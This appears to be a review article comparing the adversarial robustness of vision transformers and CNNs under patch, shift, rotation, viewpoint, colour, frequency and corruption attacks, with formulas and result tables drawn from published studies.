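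*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compares each token's distribution of values with a reference from clean images, then applies a random combination of transformations to the few tokens that differ most. Against a 40×40 patch, this raised a ViT's accuracy on ImageNet from 3.6% to 78.8%, close to its clean accuracy of 80.5%.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested STRAP-ViT against an adaptive attack, in which they optimised the patch to survive the defence's transformations and limited how unusual its tokens could look. They report that accuracy fell by no more than 15% from the clean baseline, but they describe the test in a single paragraph, without a table, the number of steps or the patch sizes. Their results also include an accuracy of 100.3%, which is impossible, and the rows for attacks with two, three and four patches are identical to those for a different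 attack with a single patch of three sizes. Until another group repeats the adaptive test, STRAP-ViT's high accuracy is good evidence only that it works against patches made without knowledge of the defence.

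## Which family copes better with rotation, shifting and warping?

Tests that include both families have produced conflicting results about which is more robust. The results vary with the size of the input patches, the training and the kind of movement. CNNs are sensitive to even small shifts, although they apply the same filters everywhere in an image and so might be expected to handle shifted objects better than ViTs, which cut the image along a fixed grid.

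### Why small shifts affect both families

Convolution commutes with shifts. If $S_k$ moves an image by k pixels and F applies a filter at every position, then, away from the edges,

$$F(S_k x)=S_k F(x)$$

Researchers call this property shift equivariance. It fails when a network skips positions to shrink its feature maps, as strides and pooling do. For example, a layer that keeps the first, third and fifth of six values reduces 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 to 0, 9, 0. If the input moves one place to the right, it becomes 0, 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, and the layer loses the 9 and keeps only 0, 0, 0. A move of two places would have preserved the 9.

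ResNet-50 shrinks a 224-pixel-wide image to a map 7 values wide, so the map is only guaranteed to shift along with the image when the image moves by a multiple of 32 pixels. The network's overlapping filters reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) showed that moving a pattern by a single pixel can greatly change a CNN's output.

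In a ViT, the equivalent step is the cutting of the image into input patches. Suppose a white bar, 16 pixels wide, exactly fills one column of patches on a black background:

| Shift to the right | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | black | white | black |
| 8 pixels | black | right half white | left half white |
| 16 pixels | black | black | white |

A 16-pixel shift moves the ViT's input patches without changing their contents, so only their position embeddings differ, but an 8-pixel shift creates half-white patches that weren't in the original image.

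In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, Ding (2023) finds that the patch grid and the position embeddings break shift equivariance, as does attention that uses only some of the tokens, as in a ViT variant called Twins. Self-attention itself doesn't break it, because reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs. Shifts of a few pixels cut Twins' accuracy from 80.57% to 62.40%. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) reports that even ViTs designed to be less sensitive to shifts remain sensitive to them.

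Both papers redesign the faulty parts and reach 100% consistency under shifts. But such guarantees typically cover circular shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, object that a turning camera brings new scenery into view. They tested AFC, a CNN with a guarantee for circular shifts, and found that a realistic one-pixel shift could still change its label on 2.7% of images.

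### Searching for the worst rotation

The standard attack comes from Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. It rotates the image by an angle θ and then shifts it, which moves the pixel at (u, v) to

$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\ \sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\delta u\\ \delta v\end{pmatrix}$$

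The attacker controls only three numbers. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 24 pixels in a 299-pixel-wide image. They compared three ways of searching this range on a ResNet-50 with 76.0% clean accuracy:

- following the gradient for 200 steps left 63.1% accuracy
- trying ten random settings and keeping the worst left 47.8%
- trying every point on a grid of 5×5 shifts and 31 angles left 31.4%

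Gradient-based attacks work well inside an Lp ball but poorly for rotations and shifts. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle and shift vary, so an attacker who follows the gradient often gets stuck at a low local maximum. Ten random guesses at the angle and shift do more damage and don't require access to the model's parameters.

Training changed the result a great deal, even though the architecture stayed the same:

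| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | One random transformation | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| Without random crops | 70.8% | 59.1% | 16.5% |
| With random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| On the worst of ten random transformations | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

The best and worst of these ResNet-50s are 36 points apart under the grid search. Adding random rotations and shifts to training helped against random transformations but hardly at all against the worst case. A matched comparison under this attack therefore requires training the models with the same crops and rotations.

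### ViTs and ResNets under the same grid search

Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran this attack on both families, using the finer grid of 2,511 transformations. Neighbouring points are 4 pixels or 2° apart, so the grid includes the awkward 8-pixel shift. They filled the empty corners with black and tested the models on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. The models were base and large ViTs, with 16×16 or 32×32 input patches, and five BiT ResNets. Each model had versions pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k and JFT-300M.

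Under small shifts, ViTs with 16×16 patches mostly kept their rank relative to the ResNets, but ViTs with 32×32 patches lost much more accuracy than comparable ResNets. Bhojanapalli and colleagues had expected that such shifts might hurt ViTs more, because ViT input patches don't overlap. They show the accuracies only in a chart, so the order of the models is clearer than the size of the gaps.

The models from the two families differed in size and clean accuracy. The JFT-300M version of ViT-B/16 scored 85.6% on the clean test images and had 86 million parameters, while the JFT-300M version of ResNet-101 scored 82.2% and had 45 million. ViT-B/32, by contrast, was at a disadvantage. With ImageNet training alone, it scored 73.0% on clean images, while a ResNet-50 with three times the usual number of channels scored 80.6% and had 207 million parameters.

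The comparison between patch sizes is better controlled because it stays within one family and one project, although larger patches also mean fewer tokens and much less computation. The ViTs with larger patches lost more accuracy under attack, so their lower clean accuracy alone doesn't explain the result.

### A test that favours ResNets

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* reached a less favourable result for plain ViTs. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) introduces GeoRobust, a black-box search that divides the range of transformations into boxes, tests the centre of each and splits the most promising boxes into thirds. This finds bad combinations with fewer queries than a full grid. The attack combined rotations of up to 20°, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and changes of scale of up to 10%. These are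 some of the results for 18 public ImageNet models:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 78.4% | 54.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.4% | 53.8% |
| ViT, 32×32 patches | 75.6% | 23.4% |
| ViT, 16×16 patches | 81.4% | 41.2% |
| Large ViT, 16×16 patches | 83.4% | 49.2% |
| Swin | 80.2% | 34.6% |
| BEiT | 83.8% | 56.4% |
| Large BEiT | 85.6% | 65.6% |

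The ViT with 16×16 patches was 12.8 points less accurate than ResNet-50 under attack, despite higher clean accuracy and more than three times as many parameters. Accuracy again varied with patch size, by 5.8 points on clean images and 17.8 points under attack.

But the differences within each family are as large as those between them. ResNet-50 beat ResNet-34 by 43 points, although their clean accuracies differed by only 14. BEiT, a transformer with nearly the same structure as ViT but pretrained to predict hidden parts of images, beat every ResNet in the test. The ResNet-50 result is also not stable. In another experiment in the same paper, with the same limits on the transformations, a ResNet-50 with 74% clean accuracy kept only 46%.

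The conflict with Bhojanapalli and colleagues could have several causes. Their shifts were smaller relative to the image, at most 4% of the width of a 384-pixel input, compared with 10% (22.4 pixels) of a 224-pixel input in the other study. They also did not change the scale, and they used BiT ResNets rather than standard ones. Neither study trained a ViT and a CNN with the same recipe. Gu and colleagues' matched DeiT-S and ResNet-50 would suit such a test, but the pair was used for patch attacks. For rotations and shifts, there is some evidence that larger input patches make a ViT more vulnerable, but almost none about the effect of attention or convolution itself.

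### Realistic shifts and newer models

Shifman and Weiss compared newer models under shifts alone. They resized each image to 256×256 pixels and moved a 224×224 window across it, so real pixels entered at the edge instead of black ones. They counted how often a model's label stayed the same under the worst permitted shift, whether or not that label was correct:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Label unchanged, 1-pixel shifts | Label unchanged, 9-pixel shifts |
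|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3% | 89.8% | 75.2% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 94.4% | 85.7% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 93.5% | 84.2% |

DINOv2, a ViT trained on unlabelled images, and ConvNeXt-L had similar clean accuracy and were within two points of each other under shifts. Their pretraining differed too much to conclude from this that the two architectures are equally robust, but a strong model from either family can still change its answer when the image moves by one pixel.

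For a plain ViT, Shifman and Weiss report only a stricter test. They used each model's internal description of an image to find the most similar image among 1,300 of the same class, then checked whether a shift changed the match. Under the worst one-pixel shift, the match stayed the same for 37.2% of images with the ViT, 46.3% with ResNet-50 and 59.2% with ConvNeXt-T. This favours the CNNs, but a changed match doesn't necessarily mean a wrong label, because all the candidate images are from the same class.

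One defence against shifts works for both families without retraining. A fixed formula scores every possible crop of the image, and the model classifies only the crop with the highest score. A slightly shifted image still contains most of the same crops, so the same crop usually scores highest and the model receives identical pixels. With one version of the formula, the label stayed the same under one-pixel shifts for 98.5% of images with ConvNeXt-L and 98.8% with DINOv2. Clean accuracy fell by 4.5 points for ConvNeXt-L and 1.7 for DINOv2.

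### Smooth warps

Flow-field attacks bend the image instead of moving it as a whole. One of them is stAdv, from *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018). Like the elastic attack by Kang and colleagues, it works by displacing pixels. The attacker looks for a field of displacements f that minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x,f)+\tau L_{\text{flow}}(f)$$

The first term is low when the model gives a wrong label. The second penalises neighbouring pixels that move differently, and τ sets the balance between the two.

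The stAdv experiments predate ViTs, so they can't rank the two families, and results for rotation are a poor substitute. A rotation has one parameter, but a flow field for a 224×224 image has 100,352, two for each pixel. The attacker can use gradients to bend the edges that most affect a particular model's prediction. A model could therefore be robust to rotations and still be easy to fool with a warp.

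### Moving the camera

A camera that moves around an object reveals new sides of it, which no shift or rotation of a flat image can do. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, search for camera positions that cause mistakes. They first train a neural radiance field, a network that learns an object's shape and colours from about 100 photographs and can then draw it from new angles. The attack looks for a whole distribution p of viewpoints v:

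$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[\ell(f(R(v)),y)\big]+\lambda H(p)$$

Here R(v) is the drawn image and H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out. Without this term, the search could settle on one exact position that a real camera would miss.

The main test used 100 synthetic objects. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 had similar accuracy on ordinary views, at 80.7% and 79.3%. These are their error rates on other views:

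| Viewpoints | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Sampled from the adversarial distribution | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| Centre of the distribution, drawn image | 98% | 92% |
| Centre of the distribution, original object | 91% | 88% |

The ViT did better, but its lead was almost the same under random views as under the adversarial distribution. It seems somewhat better at recognising unusual views in general, rather than specifically more resistant to the attack. On images of the original objects, its lead was only three objects out of 100.

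Dong and colleagues then built ImageNet-V, a set of 10,000 images from viewpoints that fool ResNet-50. Among 40 classifiers, transformers did best, but none reached 50% accuracy. A transfer test helps to check whether choosing viewpoints that fool one CNN puts other CNNs at a disadvantage. Viewpoints optimised against ResNet-50 fooled six other CNNs on 79% to 87% of images, DeiT-B on 69% and Swin-B on 60%. With viewpoints optimised against ViT-B/16 instead, the rates were 74% to 83% for the CNNs and almost unchanged for DeiT-B and Swin-B. The choice of target therefore explains only part of the transformers' lead. However, all six CNNs are older designs and most are smaller than the two transformers, so the result may not extend to ConvNeXt.

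The choice of target model did affect the ranking on ImageNet-V+, a larger set of 100,000 images taken from viewpoints that fool ViT-B/16. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), ViT-B/16 scored 11.8% on this set, below ResNet-50 at 15.7%. DeiT-B scored 17.5% and Swin-B 24.0%.

Training on adversarial viewpoints helped ViT-B/16 more than ResNet-50. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, raised accuracy under the ViewFool attack from 25.7% to 82.8% for ViT-B/16 and from 8.3% to 59.8% for ResNet-50. Both models had the same additional training, but the ViT started with higher clean accuracy (92.9% versus 85.6%) and had over three times as many parameters.

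On ImageNet-V+, the same kind of training lifted ViT-B/16 to 75.5% and ResNet-50 to only 31.3%. These scores are harder to interpret because the training and test sets draw on the same 1,000 objects, 90% of which were used in training. ViT-B/16 may have gained more partly because it memorized those objects better.

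## How do the two compare on colour, frequency and weather-like attacks?

Neither family is consistently more robust to these attacks. Normally trained ViTs tend to be easier to fool than ResNets when the attacker changes an image's phase by shifting the waves that make up the image. Recolouring gives mixed results. Scores on a broad set of attacks such as snow, stripes and warps depend at least as much on training as on architecture.

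### How an attacker optimises snow

In a 2023 revision, Kang and colleagues extended their ImageNet-UA suite to 19 non-Lp attacks. Each attack is a function A(x, δ) that distorts the image x according to a set of control values δ. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(f(A(x,\delta)),y)$$

The attacker runs PGD on the distortion's controls instead of the pixels. The distortion must be differentiable so that the attacker can backpropagate the loss through the classifier and the distortion to every control.

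For snow, the attack goes as follows:

1. The attacker starts with a grid of numbers that are nearly all zero. Each non-zero number is one snowflake, and its value sets the flake's intensity.
2. A small filter slides over the grid and turns each of these numbers into the shape of a flake. The program lays the flakes over the photograph.
3. The attacker runs the classifier and computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each flake's intensity.
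4. The attacker adjusts all the intensities in the direction that raises the loss. If their L2 length now exceeds the limit, the attacker shrinks them back to it.
5. The attacker repeats the last three steps, 100 times in all.

The attacker changes the flakes' intensities but not their positions. At medium strength the L2 limit is 15, so the attacker could set 225 flakes to an intensity of 1 or nine flakes to an intensity of 5.

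On 1,000 images, a ViT-S scored 78.6% accuracy with random snow, about the same as on clean images, and 0.8% with optimised snow. ConvNeXt-V2-T, a small version of an updated ConvNeXt, scored 81.4% with random snow and 0.6% with optimised snow.

The other attacks follow the same procedure with different controls:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | Part of the main score |
|---|---|---|
| Gabor noise | strength of striped spots scattered over the image | yes |
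| JPEG | the frequency coefficients of the compressed image | yes |
| Elastic | how far each point of the image moves | yes |
| Fog | parameters of a program that draws random fog | no |
| HSV | hue, saturation and brightness across the image | no |

The main score, UA2, is a model's average accuracy under eight attacks at medium strength. The attacks are snow, Gabor noise, JPEG, elastic warping, wood-grain rings, coloured polygons, pixelation and "glitch", which greys the image and shifts its colour channels in horizontal bars. Unlike the suite's earlier average, UA2 includes no ordinary Lp attack. Human raters correctly labelled 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked ones, but only 80.2% of those with glitches.

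Gradient-based search works much better here than for rotations. It reduced average accuracy to 7.2%, while a random search with 1,000 tries per image reduced it only to 74.1%. This is probably because random guesses can cover the three parameters of a rotation and shift fairly well, but not the intensities of hundreds of snowflakes.

### Normally trained models on ImageNet-UA

These are some of Kang and colleagues' results for models without adversarial training:

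| Model | Clean | UA2 | Snow | Gabor | JPEG | Elastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6% | 6.1% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 17.9% |
| Swin-B | 85.3% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-L | 87.3% | 19.2% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 0.0% | 39.1% |
| DINOv2, large ViT | 86.1% | 27.7% | 14.2% | 29.9% | 14.3% | 42.6% |

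Swin-B and the 89-million-parameter ConvNeXt are the closest pair in size. The original ConvNeXt of this size scored 9.7%, 5.5 points below Swin-B, while ConvNeXt-V2 scored 14.9%. ConvNeXt-V2 adds self-supervised pretraining on unlabelled images and a new normalisation layer. Together, these changes closed nearly the whole gap without adding attention. Clean accuracy also rose, from 83.8% to 84.9%, so the newer model is also the better match for Swin-B on clean images.

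A plain ViT did worse than CNNs of similar size in a smaller test on 1,000 images. ViT-S scored 6.5%, ConvNeXt-V2-T 12.2% and ResNet-50 13.2%. ViT-S was behind both CNNs under elastic warping, wood grain, glitches, pixelation and Gabor noise. Under snow, it was behind ResNet-50 but narrowly beat ConvNeXt-V2-T. But ResNet-50 had scored only 1.6% in the main results, and its accuracy under Gabor noise was 0.9% there and 30.4% in the small test. A sample of 1,000 images can't produce a difference that large, so the attack settings probably differed. The small test is therefore weak evidence against ViTs. No normally trained ViT and CNN in Kang and colleagues' tables match in size, data, clean accuracy and training recipe.

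DINOv2's high score of 27.7% also calls for caution, because it may partly reflect failed searches for adversarial images. Under PGD with an L∞ limit of four grey levels, the large DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy, but under the stronger AutoAttack it kept 0.0%. PGD evidently misses many adversarial images for this model, and the attacks in ImageNet-UA also use PGD. Kang and colleagues attribute DINOv2's performance to large-scale self-supervised pretraining, which distinguishes it from most of the other models more than attention does.

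Attacks transferred between the families about as well as within them. Distortions optimised against ViT-S lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy by 13 points more than random distortions did, and those optimised against ConvNeXt-V2 lowered it by 14 points more. ConvNeXt-V2 lost about 7 points more than under random distortions, whether the attacks were optimised against ResNet-50 or ViT-S. This suggests that the two families' weaknesses to these distortions are not very different, since otherwise attacks from another CNN should have worked clearly better on a CNN.

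### Changing the colours

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested a colour attack on both families. It replaces each colour channel with a weighted mixture of all three. For red, the formula is

$$R'=s\,\frac{\alpha_r R+\alpha_g G+\alpha_b B}{3}+b$$

with weights α between 0 and 1. Green and blue have their own weights. The scale s was 2 and the offset b was 30. For an orange pixel with R = 200, G = 100 and B = 50, red weights of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 give R' = 2·240/3 + 30 = 190. Green weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 give about 123, and blue weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9 give 180. The orange pixel becomes pinkish purple, but the object keeps its outline because every pixel follows the same rule.

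The attack fooled these shares of 1,000 images that all the models had originally classified correctly:

| Model | Type | Parameters | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | ViT | 49 million | 22.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT | 87 million | 15.2% |
| ViT-L/16 | ViT | 304 million | 12.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | about 25 million | 11.9% |
| ResNeXt-50 | CNN | 25 million | 14.9% |
| VGG16 | CNN | 138 million | 32.6% |
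| TNT-S | hybrid | 24 million | 8.1% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | hybrid | 64 million | 7.1% |

Aldahdooh and colleagues conclude that ViTs or hybrids are more robust than CNNs to this attack. The hybrids did have the lowest fooling rates, but ResNet-50 beat all three plain ViTs, even though the ViTs were larger and had more pretraining data. Of the CNNs, only the old VGG16 did worse than every ViT. TNT-S, a hybrid close to ResNet-50 in size, was fooled on 38 fewer images out of 1,000 than ResNet-50. The models had different training recipes, so the hybrids' lead can't be attributed to their mixture of layers.

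This test is also milder than a worst-case attack. Aldahdooh and colleagues drew the weights at random once and did not adapt them to any model or image. A different draw might change the models' ranking, and an attacker who optimised the weights would surely fool more images.

### Attacking magnitude and phase

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each a pattern of light and dark stripes. Broad stripes have low frequency and capture the overall layout, while narrow ones have high frequency and capture fine detail. Each wave has a magnitude, which is the strength of its stripes, and a phase, which is their position. If the stripes repeat every 16 pixels, a phase change of 90° shifts them by four pixels. An edge appears where many waves line up, so phase largely determines where edges are.

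Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, built one attack that can change either quantity, or the pixels directly:

$$x'=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big\{(M\odot\delta_{\text{mag}})\,e^{i(\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\big\}+\delta_{\text{pixel}}$$

Here M and φ are the magnitudes and phases of the original image, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. A magnitude attack multiplies the strengths by δ_mag, a phase attack adds δ_phase to the positions, and a pixel attack uses only δ_pixel. In each case the attacker minimises

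$$\lambda\|x'-x\|_2-\ell(f(x'),y)$$

so the attack tries to change the answer while keeping the visible change small. A larger λ produces a gentler attack.

A limit on phase angles and a limit on pixel values have no common unit, so Kim and colleagues compared the attacks by the image quality that remained. Their main measure was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

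MSE is the mean squared change in grey levels. At 40 dB, a typical pixel changes by about 2.6 grey levels, and at 50 dB by about 0.8. Kim and colleagues ran every attack with eight values of λ and plotted the fooling rate against PSNR to compare models at equal image quality. Three other quality measures, closer to human perception, gave similar trends.

The models tested were ResNet-50, ResNet-152, ViT-B, ViT-L, Swin-B and DeiT-S. The pixel attack was the strongest attack on both ResNets, and the phase attack was the strongest on the ViTs and Swin-B. At strengths that caused a large share of images to be misclassified, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel attacks, but less robust to magnitude and phase attacks. Swin-B was more vulnerable to magnitude and phase attacks than the plain ViTs.

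DeiT-S behaved more like a ResNet. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because it was trained to copy a CNN's outputs. Like the other transformers, a DeiT-S trained without this step was more vulnerable to the phase attack than to the pixel attack. If this explanation is right, training can change which attack works best against a transformer without any change to its architecture.

The difference between the families also depends on attack strength. Above 45 to 50 dB, where few attacks succeeded, the ViTs and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets to magnitude and phase changes. Strong phase attacks fooled the ResNets on nearly every image too, although Mondal and Jagtap's review goes further than these results in describing CNNs as relatively stable under phase changes.

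The ResNets were trained only on ImageNet with the older recipe, whereas most of the transformers were pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison using models trained only on ImageNet, though without matching the recipes, and found similar trends, so the extra data is unlikely to be the cause.

The phase attack may also have been less thorough on the ResNets. When Kim and colleagues allowed it to change only the highest frequencies, it became more effective against ResNet-50 than when it could change all of them. An attack that can change all frequencies can also change only the highest ones, so a perfect search would never do worse with more freedom. The unrestricted attack therefore understated ResNet-50's vulnerability, and the true gap between the families is probably smaller than the main results suggest. Against ViT-B, the unrestricted version was the strongest,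 as expected.

Kim and colleagues give two further reasons to think that ViTs depend on phase. In one test, they combined the magnitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these composites to the class of the photograph that supplied the phases, while ResNet-50 did so for only 2.0%. Each model chose the class of the photograph that supplied the magnitudes in fewer than 0.3% of cases. The test shows a large difference in what the two models recognise, although it doesn't involve an attack.

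Their other test is less informative because it measures tolerance of dim images. It cuts all the magnitudes by 90%, which makes the image ten times darker but leaves the relative strengths of the waves the same. ViT-B still reached 85.6% accuracy, which they take as evidence that magnitude matters little.

### Do ViTs depend on lower frequencies?

Early studies, including those by Shao and colleagues and by Benz and colleagues, suggested frequency as one reason ViTs did better under Lp attacks. On this view, gradient attacks on pixels tend to add fine detail, which CNNs rely on more than ViTs do. ViTs rely more on broad structure, which these attacks disturb less.

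Kim and colleagues accept this view of the two families but conclude that, if ViTs rely on low frequencies, an attacker can target those instead. Their phase attack mostly changed high frequencies against ResNet-50 and lower ones against ViT-B and Swin-B. Restricting the attack to the highest frequencies made it much weaker against ViT-B. The apparent advantage of ViTs therefore comes partly from the usual attacks targeting frequencies that ViTs rely on less.

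Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found a similar division using ordinary Lp attacks rather than a special frequency attack. They removed all frequencies above a cut-off from the images, then raised the cut-off step by step. With only low frequencies, CNNs classified adversarial and clean images about equally well. As the cut-off rose, their accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 images climbed to around 40% and then fell to zero, so the damage came from the middle and high frequencies. For ViT-B, Swin-B and DeiT-B, accuracy at low frequencies was already 10 to 20 points lower on adversarial images than on clean ones.

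The pattern held for four attacks, including AutoAttack, and on two further datasets, but all three datasets consist of small images. The narrowest stripes that fit in a 32×32 image repeat every two pixels, or a sixteenth of its width. In a 224×224 image, stripes of the same relative width would repeat every 14 pixels. "High frequency" in this study therefore covers much coarser structure than it does on ImageNet.

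Aldahdooh and colleagues offer conflicting evidence. In their spectral maps, the adversarial changes for a ResNet lay mainly in low frequencies, while those for ViTs spread over the whole range. They illustrate this with individual images, and the pattern varied with the attack.

Aldahdooh and colleagues' tests of image clean-up support the opposite view, that attacks on ViTs extend further into the low frequencies. After an L∞ attack of up to four grey levels, they applied JPEG compression, which discards much of an image's fine, high-frequency detail. The remaining error was 27.9% for ResNet-50 but 90.2% for ViT-B, so compression undid most of the damage to the CNN but little of the damage to the ViT. The T2T-ViT hybrids behaved like ResNet-50, with an error of about 25%.

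An attacker who knows about the compression can get round it. When Aldahdooh and colleagues optimised the attack to survive clean-up steps like this, error after compression rose to 85.4% for ResNet-50 and 94.8% for ViT-B. The attacks on the CNN had used high frequencies because those worked best, and the attacker could find other changes when those stopped working.

The frequency explanation therefore fits most of the evidence on where attacks on normally trained models do their damage. It doesn't predict which family is more robust overall, because that depends on which frequencies the attacker can use.

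### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training weakens the link between a model's architecture and the frequencies it is vulnerable to. When Chen and colleagues trained two CNNs, a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet, against L∞ attacks, the damage came from the low and middle frequencies, much as it did for normally trained ViTs. CNNs' weakness to high-frequency perturbations is therefore partly a product of ordinary training. Chen and colleagues did not run the same test on an adversarially trained ViT.

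The best-matched pair in ImageNet-UA also had adversarial training. Kang and colleagues list both models as trained against L∞ changes of up to four grey levels:

| Test | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.8% | 76.1% |
| L∞ attack, 4 grey levels | 57.1% | 58.0% |
| UA2 | 25.8% | 22.3% |
| JPEG | 52.6% | 39.0% |
| Gabor noise | 19.5% | 12.8% |
| Coloured polygons | 8.1% | 2.5% |
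| Elastic | 26.3% | 23.8% |
| Pixelation | 11.9% | 9.7% |
| Glitch | 13.8% | 12.9% |
| Wood grain | 47.2% | 47.9% |
| Snow | 27.1% | 30.2% |

ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B are similar in size, clean accuracy and robustness to the attack used in training. ViT-B has a small lead of 3.5 points on the main score, mostly from a few kinds of distortion. The JPEG attack accounts for about half of that lead, and without it ViT-B would average 22.0% and ConvNeXt-B 20.0%. ConvNeXt-B did better under snow, the only weather attack in the score. Kang and colleagues list ConvNeXt-B's training limit as eight grey levels elsewhere, so it is uncertain whether the two models trained against equally strong attacks.

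Adversarial training had a larger effect. Training ResNet-50 against L2 changes raised its UA2 score from 1.6% to 13.9%, and training it against L∞ changes of up to eight grey levels raised it to 10.0%. But both kinds of training lowered its average accuracy on unoptimised versions of the same distortions, from 55.2% to 43.2% with L2 training and 40.6% with L∞ training.

L∞ training can make colour attacks more damaging too. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) combined changes in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast with rotations of up to 10°. The attacker applies the changes one after another, uses gradients to tune each one, and searches for the most damaging order. They tested only CNNs, so their results don't compare CNNs with transformers.

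| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean | Hue only | All five changes | All five plus an L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 50.9% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ attacks | 62.4% | 38.1% | 9.0% | 2.8% |
| Against the combined attack | 60.0% | 51.0% | 38.9% | 11.8% |

The L∞-trained model did worse than the standard one under the five changes by either measure. Its fooling rate was about 86%, compared with 73%. When the changes were applied in a random order, the standard model kept 31.2% accuracy instead of 20.6%.

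The contrast with ImageNet-UA may be due to how many values the attacker can tune. The combined attack sets one value for each type of change and applies it to the whole image, while the snow and JPEG attacks tune many values separately, which is closer to the L∞ attacks used in training. These studies did not test whether a ViT trained against L∞ attacks would lose as much to simple colour changes.

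## Does the ViT advantage on common corruptions come from attention?

Attention is probably not the main reason DeiT-S handles common corruptions better than ResNet-50. DeiT-S does better even when both models get the same training, which is some of the best evidence that a ViT's architecture makes it more robust. But researchers have since built CNNs without attention that match DeiT-S, largely by copying other parts of its design. Most of the scores below are mean corruption errors (mCE) on ImageNet-C, so lower is better.

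### The case for architecture

Bai and colleagues made the strongest case. After 100 epochs of training, DeiT-S had an mCE of 48.0 and ResNet-50 had 57.9, although their clean accuracy was almost the same. To find out whether training caused the gap, they changed ResNet-50's schedule, optimiser and augmentation in turn:

| Model | Optimiser and schedule | Augmentation | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
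| ResNet-50 | SGD, stepwise decline | none | 76.9% | 57.9 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, smooth decline | none | 77.4% | 56.9 |
| ResNet-50 | AdamW, smooth decline | none | 76.4% | 59.3 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, smooth decline | RandAugment, CutMix | 76.7% | 56.3 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, smooth decline | MixUp, CutMix | 77.1% | 55.1 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, smooth decline | all three | 76.4% | 54.0 |
| ResNet-50 | SGD, smooth decline | RandAugment, MixUp | 75.7% | 52.3 |
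| ResNet-50 | AdamW, smooth decline | all three | 76.3% | 55.6 |
| DeiT-S | AdamW, smooth decline | all three | 76.8% | 48.0 |

ResNet-50 was still 7.6 points behind DeiT-S when trained with DeiT-S's full recipe. Its best recipe reduced the gap from 9.9 points to 4.3, so training accounted for more than half of it. But Bai and colleagues conclude that training is not the key factor, because no recipe closed the gap. They picked ResNet-50's best recipe by its scores on the robustness tests themselves, which favours ResNet-50. Poor tuning of these settings is therefore unlikely to explain the last 4.3 points. However, they did not report a corruption test with GELU, the activation function that had closed the gap under L∞ attacks.

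The best augmentation also depends on the threat. CutMix protected ResNet-50 best against textured patches, but adding it to RandAugment and MixUp raised the mCE from 52.3 to 54.0.

### Distillation, a hybrid and longer training

Distillation gave a similar result. A ResNet-50 trained to copy DeiT-S reached an mCE of 54.2, only 1.4 points better than the 55.6 it scores without a teacher. A DeiT-S trained to copy a ResNet-50 reached 49.3, close to its usual 48.0. Both students scored much closer to their own architecture's usual result than to their teacher's, which suggests that architecture matters. This doesn't show that attention is the cause, because the two networks also differ in their first layers, activations and normalisation.

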